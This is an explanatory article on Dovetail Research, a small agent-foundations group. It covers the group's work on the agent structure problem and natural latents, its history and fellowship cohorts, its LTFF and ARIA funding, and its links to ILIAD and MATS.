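# Dovetail Research: its funding and its place in agent foundations

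## What Dovetail Research is and how it grew

Dovetail Research is a small group that does mathematical research on what agents are, in the hope of making powerful AI systems safer. Alex Altair, an independent researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area, started it in 2024 and now leads it with Alfred Harwood, who trained as a physicist and works from Britain. The rest of the group changes from year to year, as a handful of paid fellows join for about ten weeks and some stay longer. The group has no office. Most of its work appears first as posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety research circulates before or instead of being published in a journal.

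The group works on agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals, optimization and world models are. The research is meant to help make powerful AI safe. An agent, roughly, is anything that acts to bring about some outcome, and a world model is a part of a system that represents its environment well enough to predict it. The field's open questions are very basic. The Alignment Forum's *Agent foundations* includes, among others, how a mind can reason about a world too large for it to consider whole, and how it can reason when it hasn't worked out everything that follows from its own beliefs. Researchers in the field share no settled concepts or methods, so much of their work is looking for definitions. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* uses Thomas Kuhn's vocabulary to describe this lack of shared concepts and methods.

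### The agent structure problem

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it has warmed up. From outside this looks a little like purpose, because if someone opens a window, the thermostat counteracts the cold air until the temperature comes back. But the mechanism inside may be nothing more than a strip of metal that bends as it cools, with no part that represents the room, the window or the weather.

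A commenter on *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* (2022), a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, imagined a thermostat that must hold a room at its temperature while a hostile human civilization tries to cool the room down. An ordinary thermostat's bending strip couldn't do this. The device would have to notice people heading for the power line, for example, and prepare for them, and it is hard to see how it could do so without something inside it that predicts what people will do. The agent structure problem is the general question of whether a system that reliably behaves like an agent must also be built like one inside. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* presents it as a conjecture that nobody has yet formalized, and traces it within the field to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant and then to Wentworth, who popularized it.

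Control engineers already have a modest version of the answer. Under their internal model principle, a controller can exactly cancel a given class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) pairs this principle with the example of a home thermostat. To return to exactly the right temperature after a sudden, lasting cold snap, a thermostat needs an integrator, a part that keeps a running total of past errors. If the outdoor temperature rises and falls in a regular wave, it needs an oscillator with the same rhythm. The controller therefore contains a sort of model, whether or not its designer thought of it as one. But the principle applies to kinds of signals specified in advance, and an integrator is much simpler than a plan. Harwood, who has worked on a related result called the good regulator theorem, says openly that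 he studies the theorem for agent foundations and expects little from it for practical control engineering.

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, sketched what a general theorem might look like. He starts with a "policy", his neutral word for a thing that may or may not be an agent. At each step the policy receives an observation from its environment and returns an action. Run every policy in a whole class of environments for t steps and score how well each does. Then keep only the policies that fall short of the ideal score by at most δ and whose description is no longer than n. For every policy π that survives, the theorem would guarantee a minimum of agent structure:

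struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

Here struct is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is an ideal agent, and ε is the slack in the guarantee. If ε is 1 everywhere, the statement is true but uninformative. Altair wants an ε that shrinks toward zero as the trial gets longer and the shortfall gets smaller. Given such a function, one could use a trained model's size, the length of its run and its score to calculate the lowest value struct could have for that model.

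The limit on length is meant to exclude look-up tables. A table that listed the best action for every possible history of observations would behave perfectly but have no agent structure. It would also be huge. If each observation is a single bit, a table for histories of thirty steps needs more than a billion rows, so a cap on n excludes it, though the cap mustn't be so tight that it excludes agents too. The variety of environments also matters, because in mazes without loops the rule "stay against the left wall" always finds the exit, and nobody would call that rule an agent.

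All this is a sketch, as Altair stressed. He gave most of the objects a type but no definition, so the problem is not yet even a conjecture. The worst gap is struct, which has to specify what it means to be built like an agent and how to measure the degree to which something is.

Wentworth wanted the world model and the search process each to be a distinct subsystem that exchanges information with the rest only through a narrow channel. He gave no credit for proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had them. By that standard, the good regulator theorem of 1970, often summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", earns no credit. Another commenter on his post replied that for any agent that separates modelling from planning, one could write a second program that mixes the two, never stores an overall picture of the world, and still arrives at the same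 plan. The second program generally needs more computation, however, and the commenter thought the really interesting theorem would be that the most efficient version has to keep the two separate. Natural selection is also a hard case, because it fits organisms to their surroundings very well, yet it's far from clear what would count as its model or its plan.

Dovetail is more lenient. Its *Agent* describes five parts: a boundary, input and output channels, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism such as planning or search that uses the other parts to pick actions. The boundary may be fuzzy and the world model may be mixed up with the planning, as long as one can say how far a given system is from the ideal. That seems sensible, since a trained neural network probably won't have clearly separated parts. But the whole difficulty then lies in defining the quantity struct,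 which hasn't been done yet.

The group also argues informally that the world model must be there. The same actions can improve matters in one environment and make them worse in another, so a system that does well in all of them must be using its observations to work out which one it is in, and must therefore have some kind of model. The last step is weak, because a thermostat also responds to its observations and does the right thing on both warm and cold days, yet its metal strip models nothing. The argument works only if the environments are too varied for any short rule of reaction to handle, and most of the problem is specifying how varied they must be.

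### What the group bets on

Altair's *What structure is and why it matters* (2024) argues that a machine's internal structure matters even if the machine behaves well. Many data centres use enormous amounts of computing and data just to serve images, and we can tell that these aren't the dangerous ones, so capability alone can't be the problem. When people worry that an AI system is "goal-directed", or that it searches through plans where a safer one would follow a bundle of habits, they are talking about its internal structure. Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* adds that a system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas a system with the internal structure of an agent will keep behaving like one in new situations.

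Dovetail's first bet, set out in *Our research agenda*, is that many parts of the arguments for catastrophic risk from AI can become mathematical theorems. These arguments are conceptual, whereas we know from experience that malaria is dangerous and understand the physics of supervolcanoes. They give little precise guidance beyond not building the AI, and many machine learning engineers remain unpersuaded. Theorems could guide safer development and bring more people into agreement. Dovetail does not do formal verification, in which engineers prove that a particular piece of software meets its specification.

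Its other bets concern the design of AI systems. The group thinks that safety depends largely on general features of a system's architecture: how strong an optimizer it is, whether its optimizing stays within a limited domain, and how close it comes to an ideal agent. It also thinks that mathematics can reveal these features efficiently, without experiments on existing models, and that the conclusions will apply to the systems companies build. These bets all have to be right. A theorem about domain-limited optimizers is little use to someone who cannot tell whether a given neural network is one, so the group also wants a formal test, described in Dovetail's *Defining agents*, for whether a system contains an agent and where.

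Dovetail argues that the agent structure problem is worth settling whatever the answer. If behaviour does imply structure, observers can put a bound on how agentic a system is without examining its internals, and training already produces a performance score that might serve as the measure of behaviour. If it doesn't, systems can perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and those systems should be less dangerous. Altair said in his talk that the naive answer is no, and that the work lies in finding conditions under which behaviour does imply structure. Dovetail's argument is therefore a little too reassuring, because which of these benefits applies depends on whether real training meets those conditions.

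### From a camp project to a group

Altair dropped out of college twice, according to Dovetail's *Contributors*, and was later a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organization where much of agent foundations began, and a scholar at MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he wrote that an additional person would do more good by slowing AI down than by joining his line of work, but that his comparative advantage in theorizing outweighed this.

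In early 2024 he led a project on the agent structure problem at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which volunteers join a research lead for about three months. He had six teammates, each working a few hours a week. One was Harwood, who had just come from physics and whose doctorate at University College London was on feedback loops in quantum mechanics. The team took about six weeks to understand the problem, and the camp ended before they found a theorem to prove.

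That September, with a grant from a donor-supported fund, Altair advertised for somebody to work with him half-time for three months. The selection process included a twenty-minute conversation, an hour-long interview, a paid project proposal and a second long interview. Fourteen people applied, and he interviewed four and accepted three. Of those he didn't accept, some seemed to be applying for any job involving AI, some knew too little mathematics, and some were too advanced in mathematics or in their careers for him to help. Harwood continued from the camp without having to apply, which made four fellows. The other three were students: Dalcy Ku at Harvard, José Pedro Faustino at the University of São Paulo, and Daniel C, a master's student in applied mathematics at Imperial College London.

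Altair let each of them follow their own interests, and found that he couldn't keep up with the technical detail of four separate projects. Most of the three months went to learning the field, as had happened at the camp, so he extended the fellowship by another four months. He chose the name Dovetail during this first round. He wanted a research agenda to define the group, more than any particular set of people, and he did not want to be its visible focus. He also put up a website and a wiki for Dovetail. The wiki is written throughout as what "we" believe, although Altair explains in *About this wiki* that he was its only writer when it began.

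By September 2025 Harwood was joint leader, and the group had funding from ARIA, the British government's agency for speculative research. In 2025 Dovetail advertised for roughly four to six people besides the two leaders, from keen undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, for ten weeks with the chance of staying a year. The selection steps were the same as before. This cohort started in November 2025 and was probably larger than planned. As it began winding down in late January 2026, *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* described seven talks, with more to come, too many to fit into one day. If each talk had a different speaker, there were at least seven fellows.

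Their subjects ranged from the theory of reward functions to the internal model principle, and one talk addressed the agent structure problem directly by treating policies as finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of states. Santiago Cifuentes worked on a theorem from outside the group. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues had shown that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, someone can reconstruct its environment from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended this result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

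Dovetail's next round, in 2026, was narrower, with world models as its running theme. Because of conditions on the funding, it was open only to people living in the United Kingdom and eligible to work there. Applications closed on 17 May, and fellows had to start by 1 June and finish by the middle of August. The leaders again planned for roughly four to six people, but they dropped the second long interview and chose fellows based on their written proposals. An extension was possible only if the money allowed, whereas the previous cohort could hope for a year. Altair has since announced another set of closing talks, presumably for these fellows.

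Dovetail's legal status is unclear. It describes itself as a research group and an "international, distributed team" in both of its later advertisements, and names no company or charity as the employer in either. In early 2025 Altair was still writing about steps toward making it "an actual org", by which he mainly meant having enough money to employ people full-time for at least a year. Harwood's latest posts include an explainer of Sam Eisenstat's paper on "condensation", with thanks to Cifuentes for comments on the draft. Neither leader has announced another cohort in recent posts.

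## Who has paid for Dovetail and what the money bought

Dovetail has had two significant funders. One is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which uses donations to make mostly small grants, many of them to individual AI safety researchers. It is run by EA Funds, part of the effective altruism movement. The other is ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Altair and Harwood each received a small LTFF stipend before Dovetail existed, which brings the total to four grants.

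| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LTFF | Altair | $8,000 | A stipend to develop a framework of optimization |
| April 2023 | LTFF | Harwood | $11,000 | A six-month stipend for research on decision theory and AI |
| January 2024 | LTFF | Altair | $60,000 | Paying people to do research with him |
| 2025 | ARIA | Dovetail, under Harwood | Not public | Theoretical AI safety research, including fellows' pay |

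### The small grants

One online list of grants dates Altair's $8,000 grant to 2022, but the fund managers' own report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), dates the decision to February 2023. The grant was small even for the LTFF, whose 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 averaged about $37,000. The managers explained their reasoning for about fifteen of these. Altair and Harwood get one line each in a long table, so there is no public account of why the fund chose either of them.

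Dovetail's future leaders got their money at a bad time for applicants. The fund had raised its standard at the end of 2022 because less money was available, and Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. By July 2023 the fund held just under $1 million, about a month's spending. Still, its support for Dovetail's future leaders was small compared with the $180,000 it gave John Wentworth in September 2022 for a year's research.

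The $60,000 grant is dated January 2024, although Altair still called it recent when he advertised for a collaborator that September. He paid one of the future fellows with his own money between applying for the grant and receiving it.

The LTFF is now closing, so someone in Altair's position would have to apply elsewhere. Manifund, an open platform founded in 2023, lets individual grantmakers decide independently and can pay within days. JueYan Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, founded the same year, pools money from several donors and also aims to make grants quickly. BlueDot Impact, originally a training organization, began making quick grants to individuals and new projects in 2026, and these may be the closest to an $8,000 stipend.

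### Where the $60,000 went

Altair published his accounts before he had spent all the money. By mid-February 2025 he had paid his four fellows about $24,000 at $25 an hour, for about 1,000 hours of work, or roughly half a full-time year for one person. He had planned on about twenty hours a week from each fellow, but they worked somewhat less, which left more money for the extension. He thought the rate was comparable to a graduate student's pay but admitted that it wasn't much for someone living in the San Francisco Bay Area.

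He also spent some of the grant on skilled people for other services. He wanted to buy computer-checked proofs of two theorems, the internal model principle and the good regulator theorem, written in the proof language Lean. Plenty of contractors were interested, but he didn't buy the proofs because the likely cost was far above what he thought they were worth. AI systems have since become very good at writing Lean, so the same job would probably be much cheaper now.

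The money went into Altair's personal bank account, and he reported it to the US tax authorities as income. The fund's offer explicitly said he could keep all of it as salary, but he chose to spend it on other people and was unsure whether to report any salary for himself. He expected three more months of the fellowship to bring total spending to about $60,000, and planned to reconsider then whether to keep paying researchers himself. If spending went as he expected, the grant paid for very little of Altair's own time, and the true cost of the first round, including that time, was higher than $60,000.

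Altair also opened a Patreon page, where supporters can pay for more researcher hours. He asked people who earn their living in AI safety not to use it, since some of the money that moves from one part of the field to another is lost to taxes and fees. The page seems to have been a sideline, and he mainly wanted another grant.

The fellows produced eight posts in their 1,000 hours. Four explain existing mathematics, two contain original results that Altair calls small, and two set out ideas that nobody has yet formalized. Dalcy Ku also wrote three shorter notes. Dividing $24,000 by eight gives $3,000 a post. This figure is crude because the fellows spent most of the period learning the field, which those who stay on won't have to repeat.

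There were no papers. Altair explained that there were no results to put in one, and that turning what they had into papers would mostly waste readers' time. He thought agent foundations was slower than experimental work, where a team can train a small model and have something to report in three months. But he also partly blamed himself, because he could think of other researchers who had produced comparable results that quickly, and he wondered whether encouraging explainers had taken time away from research. This account is fairly damaging, and he wrote it while applying for more money, which is a good reason to believe it.

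### The ARIA seed

ARIA spends most of its money through large programmes, each with its own director. Directors can also award opportunity seeds, which are grants or contracts for small projects outside the programmes. ARIA's *Opportunity Seeds* (2025) invited proposals that January in an area called Mathematics for Safe AI, then led by David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. A seed could be worth £10,000 to £500,000 and last up to two years. The application was three pages long, and ARIA hoped applicants would spend no more than two or three hours writing it. The deadline was 11 February 2025, a few days before Altair drew up his accounts.

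ARIA's criteria suited a group like Dovetail unusually well. ARIA asked whether an idea would show something important if it worked, and accepted that it might not. It wanted evidence that applicants understood their problem deeply and were driven to work on it, and said it cared less about their CVs. It also favoured projects that other funders neglect and that would probably not happen without its money. The work ARIA said it would be excited to fund included mathematical theories of what AI systems represent internally, a description that nearly fits Dovetail's work on world models.

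ARIA was stricter about location. For the vast majority of applicants, more than half of the project had to take place in the United Kingdom, counting both costs and people's time, though ARIA could make an exception for an overseas project it found compelling. It also usually wanted project leads to spend at least half their time on the project, and ideally 80%. Altair lives in California and Harwood in Britain, which is probably why ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail's seed under Harwood's name alone.

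By default, winners had to agree to release everything they produced under open licences. This changes little for Dovetail, which already posts its work on LessWrong. It could matter if the group ever proved a theorem that was more useful for building powerful agents than for making them safe, because under the standard terms it could not keep the theorem private.

ARIA had planned to fund about ten proposals, and its list now has fifteen, all still marked active in June 2026. Some are quite close to Dovetail's interests. For example, Vanessa Kosoy's group CORAL works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, and Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Nathaniel Virgo are trying to combine descriptions of a system as a physical object and as something that has intentions. Others, such as a benchmark from the American company Galois, are about checking that software or hardware does what its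 designers specified.

The two funders also have some people in common. The LTFF had earlier given Kosoy $100,000 and supported Francis Rhys Ward, who holds another of the fifteen seeds. It had also paid for fellowships run by Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme in this area. A seed from ARIA is therefore weaker evidence of interest from outside the AI safety community than one might expect from a government agency, although ARIA did have to judge the proposals against its own criteria.

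### What the fellows cost

Dovetail offered fellows the full-time equivalent of £36,000 a year in 2025 and £62,400 a year, or £30 an hour, in 2026. Ten weeks is 10/52 of a year, so if everyone works full time, the fellows' pay comes to roughly the following.

| Round | Full-time rate | One fellow, ten weeks | Four fellows | Six fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | £36,000 a year | £6,900 | £27,700 | £41,500 |
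| 2026 | £62,400 a year | £12,000 | £48,000 | £72,000 |

These are estimates of what the advertised cohorts would cost, not figures from Dovetail's books. If every fellow worked half-time, the totals would halve. The estimates leave out the leaders' pay, any employer taxes or administrative fees, and the £200 that Dovetail paid each applicant who wrote a project proposal. They also leave out extensions, which could easily have cost more than the cohort itself. One fellow who stayed for a full year at the 2025 rate would cost about as much as five who left after ten weeks.

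The 2025 rate works out at about £17 an hour, slightly less than the $25 that Altair had paid out of the LTFF grant. The next year's rate was 73% higher, and Dovetail gave no reason for the rise. It may have had trouble recruiting, since its funding conditions now excluded anyone living outside the United Kingdom. Or the leaders may have had money left and little time to use it, because the same conditions required the fellowship to end by mid-August. If so, and if the previous cohort had included many people from abroad, the rule that most of a project must happen in Britain would also explain the exclusion.

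### How large the award was

Neither Dovetail nor ARIA gives a funding figure with its description of the project, but ARIA publishes a quarterly list of the grants and contracts it has signed for more than £25,000. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for April to June lists three awards under Mathematics for Safe AI, to the universities of Glasgow, Manchester and Oxford, each worth between £478,000 and £500,000. The July to September edition of *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists ten more, the smallest of them £87,889. The thirteen awards average about £340,000.

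Dovetail's name is on neither list. It said in its 2025 advertisement, which closed in mid-September, that it had recently received the grant, so the award ought to be there under some other name. Four grants from the summer have no obvious project attached:

- £417,729 to Ashgro Inc, over 18 months
- £397,258 to Ashgro Inc, over 12 months
- £299,760 to an individual whose name ARIA removed, over 12 months
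- £343,754 to Ashgro Inc, over 15 months

Ashgro is a fiscal sponsor, an American charity that receives grants for AI safety projects and handles their accounts and staffing so that they don't have to set up their own charities. One of its many projects is Timaeus, another of ARIA's fifteen seed holders, whose executive director praises the service in Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*. So at least one of the three Ashgro grants may well belong to Timaeus, and nothing public connects the other two to Dovetail.

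The individual's grant began on 12 August 2025 and was to last a year, which matches Dovetail's mid-August 2026 deadline. But the dates alone don't show that the two are connected. Ward's seed is also in a single researcher's name, and ARIA doesn't always file grants where one would expect. It seems to have recorded the seed of the forecasting company Metaculus under a different heading.

The amount of Dovetail's award remains unknown. If it is one of these four grants, it was worth between about £300,000 and £418,000, at least six times the LTFF's $60,000. The ten-week fellowships would then have been the smaller part of the budget. At the rates above, pay for the seven full-time fellows in the first ARIA cohort and the six in the second would have come to about £120,000, less than half of the smallest grant. The rest would have gone on extensions, overheads and the leaders, who could at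 last have been paid properly for their own research.

### One award or two

In April 2026 Dovetail placed a notice with the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) saying it had "recently received funding from ARIA". The 2026 advertisement contains the same claim. Taken literally, "recently" suggests a new grant, since the first was at least seven months old by then.

It was more likely the same grant. Much of the 2026 advertisement repeats the 2025 text word for word, including most of the sentence about the grant. According to the earlier version, the money would fund team members "over the next year", and a year from the late summer of 2025 ends at about the deadline for the 2026 fellows to finish. ARIA's later lists also suggest that it was the same grant. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for January to March shows no new awards under Mathematics for Safe AI, and the April to June edition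 shows one, worth £202,324, to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

This doesn't quite rule out a second award. ARIA could have signed one between October and December 2025, or increased the first by less than half its value, which would not appear among the amendments it publishes. It is also unclear whether Dovetail has had any funding since August 2026.

### ARIA's turn to verified software

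ARIA's priorities have meanwhile moved away from Dovetail's kind of work. Its main programme in this area is the £59 million Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple planned to build mathematical tools for describing the world and proving things about it, develop specialized AI systems that would use them, and then demonstrate the result in settings such as energy grids and supply chains. In late 2025 ARIA dropped the original plan for the specialized systems. It later cancelled a second round of funding for the demonstrations because, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, frontier AI had advanced faster than the agency projected and developers had made powerful systems openly available when it had hoped they might not. Ammann took over from Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser.

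Under a revised plan from May 2026, the programme focuses on tools that let AI agents carry out formal verification, mainly for cybersecurity. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a team that builds secure products for the programme can receive between £2.5 million and £3.5 million. That is at least five times the largest possible seed.

Seeds are formally separate from ARIA's programmes, and the revised plan does not affect existing seed holders' contracts. ARIA now includes Mathematics for Safe AI in an experiment with rolling seed calls, and still refers applicants to the original 2025 document for what is in scope. Dovetail could in principle apply again with the same proposal while the experiment lasts.

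Getting more money from ARIA after a seed is harder. One of ARIA's questions in 2025 was whether promising early results would make it want to "double down on the bet" with more money. It has since done so for Galois, raising its seed contract for a formal verification benchmark from £177,006 to £3,384,131 in June 2026. Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn and is much more like Dovetail, got only £186,017 more, for six months, in a grant signed in February, three months before the revised plan. Dovetail does not do formal verification and has no product to secure, so unless its theorems turn out to be useful to people who verify software, it can realistically expect only another seed from ARIA.

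## Ties to natural abstractions research, ILIAD and MATS

Harwood spent some of his ARIA-funded time on a problem posed by John Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell. Much of Dovetail's work draws on Wentworth's ideas, beginning with the agent structure problem, and some of the first fellows read his posts on natural latents together. Wentworth and Dovetail also collaborated directly on one proof, but no money seems to have passed between them, and the group doesn't list him as a contributor.

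### Natural abstractions and natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis is Wentworth's claim that many different minds studying the same world will settle on roughly the same concepts. If he is right, a powerful AI system probably has something close to our concept of a tree or a person, and researchers can hope to find it inside the system. Otherwise, the system's concepts may be ones we can't translate into our own.

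Natural latents are Wentworth's attempt to make this precise. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what people do observe. It is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know the latent, the parts of the system tell you nothing more about each other.
- **Redundancy:** you can still work out the latent with any one part left out.

Suppose you flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. If the first batch has 700 heads, you will expect about 700 in the second. But if you already knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first batch would give you no new information about the second. The bias therefore satisfies a condition called mediation. It also satisfies a second condition, redundancy, because you can estimate it to within a few percentage points from either batch alone. Since it meets both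 conditions, the bias is approximately a natural latent. The number of heads in the first batch is not a natural latent. It satisfies mediation, since it contains all the information the first batch has about the second, but it fails redundancy because you can't recover it from the second batch.

Wentworth makes the connection with different minds through a thought experiment in *Natural Latents*. Alice and Bob agree about what they will observe but may explain it with different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, perhaps with some random noise, whatever latent Bob uses. Broadly, she can have this guarantee only if hers is a natural latent.

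### The deterministic latents problem

No finite number of flips reveals every decimal place of a coin's bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use two definitions, which differ in how they treat this leftover uncertainty. Write X and Y for the two parts and Λ for the latent. A stochastic natural latent keeps three quantities below some small error ε:

I(X; Y | Λ) ≤ ε, I(Λ; X | Y) ≤ ε, I(Λ; Y | X) ≤ ε

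The first is the number of bits that X and Y still tell you about each other once you know Λ. The other two measure how much one part would add to your knowledge of Λ if you already had the other. A deterministic natural latent must meet the same mediation condition, but the redundancy conditions become stricter:

H(Λ | X) ≤ ε, H(Λ | Y) ≤ ε

Here H is all the uncertainty about Λ that remains after you see one part, including uncertainty that the other part wouldn't remove either.

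In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. This is easy to show when the error is zero. The possible outcomes then fall into separate blocks, the variables X and Y are independent within each block, and the label of the block is a deterministic natural latent. It is harder to show that a small error in the stochastic latent leads to only a small error in the deterministic one.

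They had good reason to want the result. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* proves that deterministic natural latents are approximately unique, so two minds that each find one have found nearly the same thing. The guarantees are weaker for stochastic latents, and the 2025 version of *Natural Latents* says that an earlier draft relying on them had an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout. But most of what people infer about the world is uncertain, as a coin's bias is, so a theory limited to deterministic latents might apply to very little.

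Harwood responded to the bounty with a comment about 32 coins whose chances of landing heads rise in equal steps. Each has a five-digit binary label, from 00000 for a coin that never lands heads to 11111 for one that always does. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it in two batches of 200. Neighbouring coins differ by six or seven heads per batch on average, and near the middle of the range, chance alone typically shifts the count by about seven. One batch therefore can't reliably identify the whole label, but it usually reveals the first digit. Harwood suggested keeping that digit and discarding the noisy ones.

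Someone pointed out in reply that the first digit alone is a poor mediator. Coins whose label starts with 1 range from nearly fair to certain heads, so a first batch with 190 heads still gives a lot of information about the second. Discarding more digits makes the label easier to recover but worse at mediating. A proof along these lines would have to show that some cut-off always keeps both errors small. Dovetail suggested the problem to applicants for its 2025 fellowship, with Harwood's comment as a possible starting point.

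### A flawed proof and its replacement

That August, Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), and closed the bounty. In the coin example, their method would replace the true label with one drawn at random from the labels that fit the first batch. It would then look for a latent for which any improvement on one condition would make another worse, and merge any of its values that led to the same predictions. They had spent most of four months on the problem and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

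Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had been about to try for the bounty themselves, as a Dovetail project, but decided to study the proof and tighten its bound instead. After about twenty hours they found a fatal flaw, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026). One step should have multiplied the error by a small number at most, but in some cases it could increase the error without limit. Lorell helped them strengthen their counterexamples, and he and Wentworth couldn't repair the proof.

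This work was useful and is the clearest case of Dovetail changing what researchers outside the group believed. The attempt to replace the proof was less successful. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for cases where the best deterministic latent is much worse than the best stochastic one. The worst ratio they found was about 1.82 when X and Y can each take two values, and the largest reliable ratios clustered around 1.79 when each can take three. They almost had a proof for the special case where X and Y are both fair coin flips, possibly correlated.

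For the general case they tried three very simple latents: one that never varies, one that copies X and one that copies Y. The best of these always has an error of at most

min[ I(X; Y), H(X | Y), H(Y | X) ]

They hoped to show that no stochastic latent could do much better than this, but a commenter pointed out an obstacle. Let X and Y be long strings of random bits that share their first half and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, but each of the three quantities above is large. So the approach can't work for variables in general, though it might still work for two-valued ones. Harwood and Gillen ended their post without a good lead and guessed that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in a year or two.

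It took seven months. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, announced a proof in Lean that he had produced with frontier language models after about a month of experiments. For any X and Y with finitely many values, and any latent Λ, there is a deterministic function Γ of X and Y such that

I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y) ≤ C × [ I(X; Y | Λ) + I(Λ; X | Y) + I(Λ; Y | X) ]

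where C is the same for every case. Somebody else had already written the conjecture in Lean, independently and without AI, and Lorell's proof establishes that version too. So the question has an answer, and it is yes.

The first value of C was 1771, far above the 9 of the failed proof. Commenters working with AI systems reduced it to 698 and then 96. One of them also proved that it can't be below about 1.95 and extended the theorem to any number of variables. But the proof is so ugly that Lorell declined to write it out in prose, and he admitted he hadn't gone over its internals carefully. He wants a smaller constant partly because he expects a tighter proof to explain more.

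One commenter wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and only redundancy gets worse. A counterexample from Claude Opus 5 rules this out. Let X be a fair coin flip, let Y be a noisy copy of it, and let the latent reveal X with a small probability λ and otherwise reveal nothing. This latent mediates slightly better than a constant, and its redundancy error shrinks with λ. A deterministic latent can't reveal X only some of the time, so it either is constant, and mediates slightly worse than the stochastic one, or has a redundancy error that doesn't shrink with λ.

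People disagree about how much this matters to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell treated the conjecture as the main obstacle to their work in 2025, but a commenter who had used many AI tokens to work on improving the bound doubted that it was particularly important to the broader agenda. The theorem also assumes that a stochastic natural latent exists. It does not establish how often the real world contains one, or whether a trained neural network would find it.

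Robert Adragna, a fellow in the cohort that began in November 2025, worked on questions closer to that gap. He asked what the hypothesis assumes about the world and how to test it on existing language models. He also asked whether it is supported by the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different neural networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Networks might be similar only because they learned from similar data, and Adragna asked whether a completely unbiased dataset is possible. He also asked how abstractions can be universal if they also depend on an observer's goals.

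Dovetail is interested in the hypothesis but doesn't necessarily endorse it. Harwood has objected that many systems don't seem to converge on the same abstractions.

### ILIAD

ILIAD is a series of conferences on the mathematics of AI alignment. Each is largely an "unconference", where participants propose and lead the sessions. The first took place in summer 2024 (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, *Announcing ILIAD*, 2024). The second ran from 25 to 29 August 2025 at Lighthaven in Berkeley, and the organizers expected more than 100 people. They scheduled the third for 3 to 7 August 2026 at the same venue and planned for 150 to 200 people (ILIAD, *Announcing*, 2026).

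ILIAD named no funder when it announced the 2026 meeting, although tickets are free and some participants get help with travel. Iliad, the organization behind the conferences, has also moved into training. Its *Announcing* (2026) advertised a three-week taught course in Berkeley and a three-month research fellowship in London, with a travel and housing allowance of $6,000 a month. The fellowship is in applied mathematics for alignment, so it probably appeals to many of the people Dovetail would like to recruit.

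ILIAD and Dovetail also cover some of the same topics. ILIAD's programme includes agent foundations and computational mechanics, which studies how much of a process's past one must remember to predict its future. Léo Cymbalista, another of the Dovetail fellows who started in November 2025, was writing an explainer on computational mechanics.

There is no record of a formal link between Dovetail and ILIAD, and it's unclear whether anyone from Dovetail has attended. None of the six people ILIAD (2025) listed as confirmed for the second meeting belongs to the group, but an advance list would miss most speakers at an unconference. Altair wrote in early 2025 that he kept getting invited to conferences and workshops, but he didn't say which. There is also no record of a Dovetail paper in the ILIAD proceedings, for which Wentworth and Lorell wrote the earlier natural latents draft that they later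 called mediocre.

Nora Ammann, the ARIA programme director, helped launch the ILIAD conferences. This connects ILIAD to ARIA, but we can infer little about Dovetail from it.

### MATS

MATS, which had supported more than 630 researchers by August 2026, has a more definite connection with Dovetail because Altair went through the programme. Dovetail doesn't give the year or name his mentor. Wentworth is the best guess, since SERI MATS (2022), as the programme was then called, listed him as a mentor for that winter, and Altair said in early 2025 that he had been doing research for three years. But the list also included Vanessa Kosoy and several other theorists, and Altair may have been in a different cohort. There is no sign of money passing between MATS and Dovetail.

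MATS still covers agent foundations in its 2026 theory track, for which it seeks people with "deep mathematical maturity", much as Dovetail does. Someone who wants to enter the field can therefore apply to either. The table compares Dovetail's 2025 terms with those in MATS's *Autumn 2026* (2026) and its other announcements for the same round.

| | Dovetail, 2025 | MATS, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
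| Length | 10 weeks, half-time to full-time | 10 weeks |
| Pay | £36,000 a year, pro rata | $5,000 a month |
| Other support | None advertised | Housing, meals, travel, offices and $8,000 a month for computing |
| Place | Remote | Berkeley and London |
| Supervision | Altair and Harwood, with two to five meetings a week | An outside mentor |
| Extension | Up to a year for some fellows | 6 to 12 months, by application |

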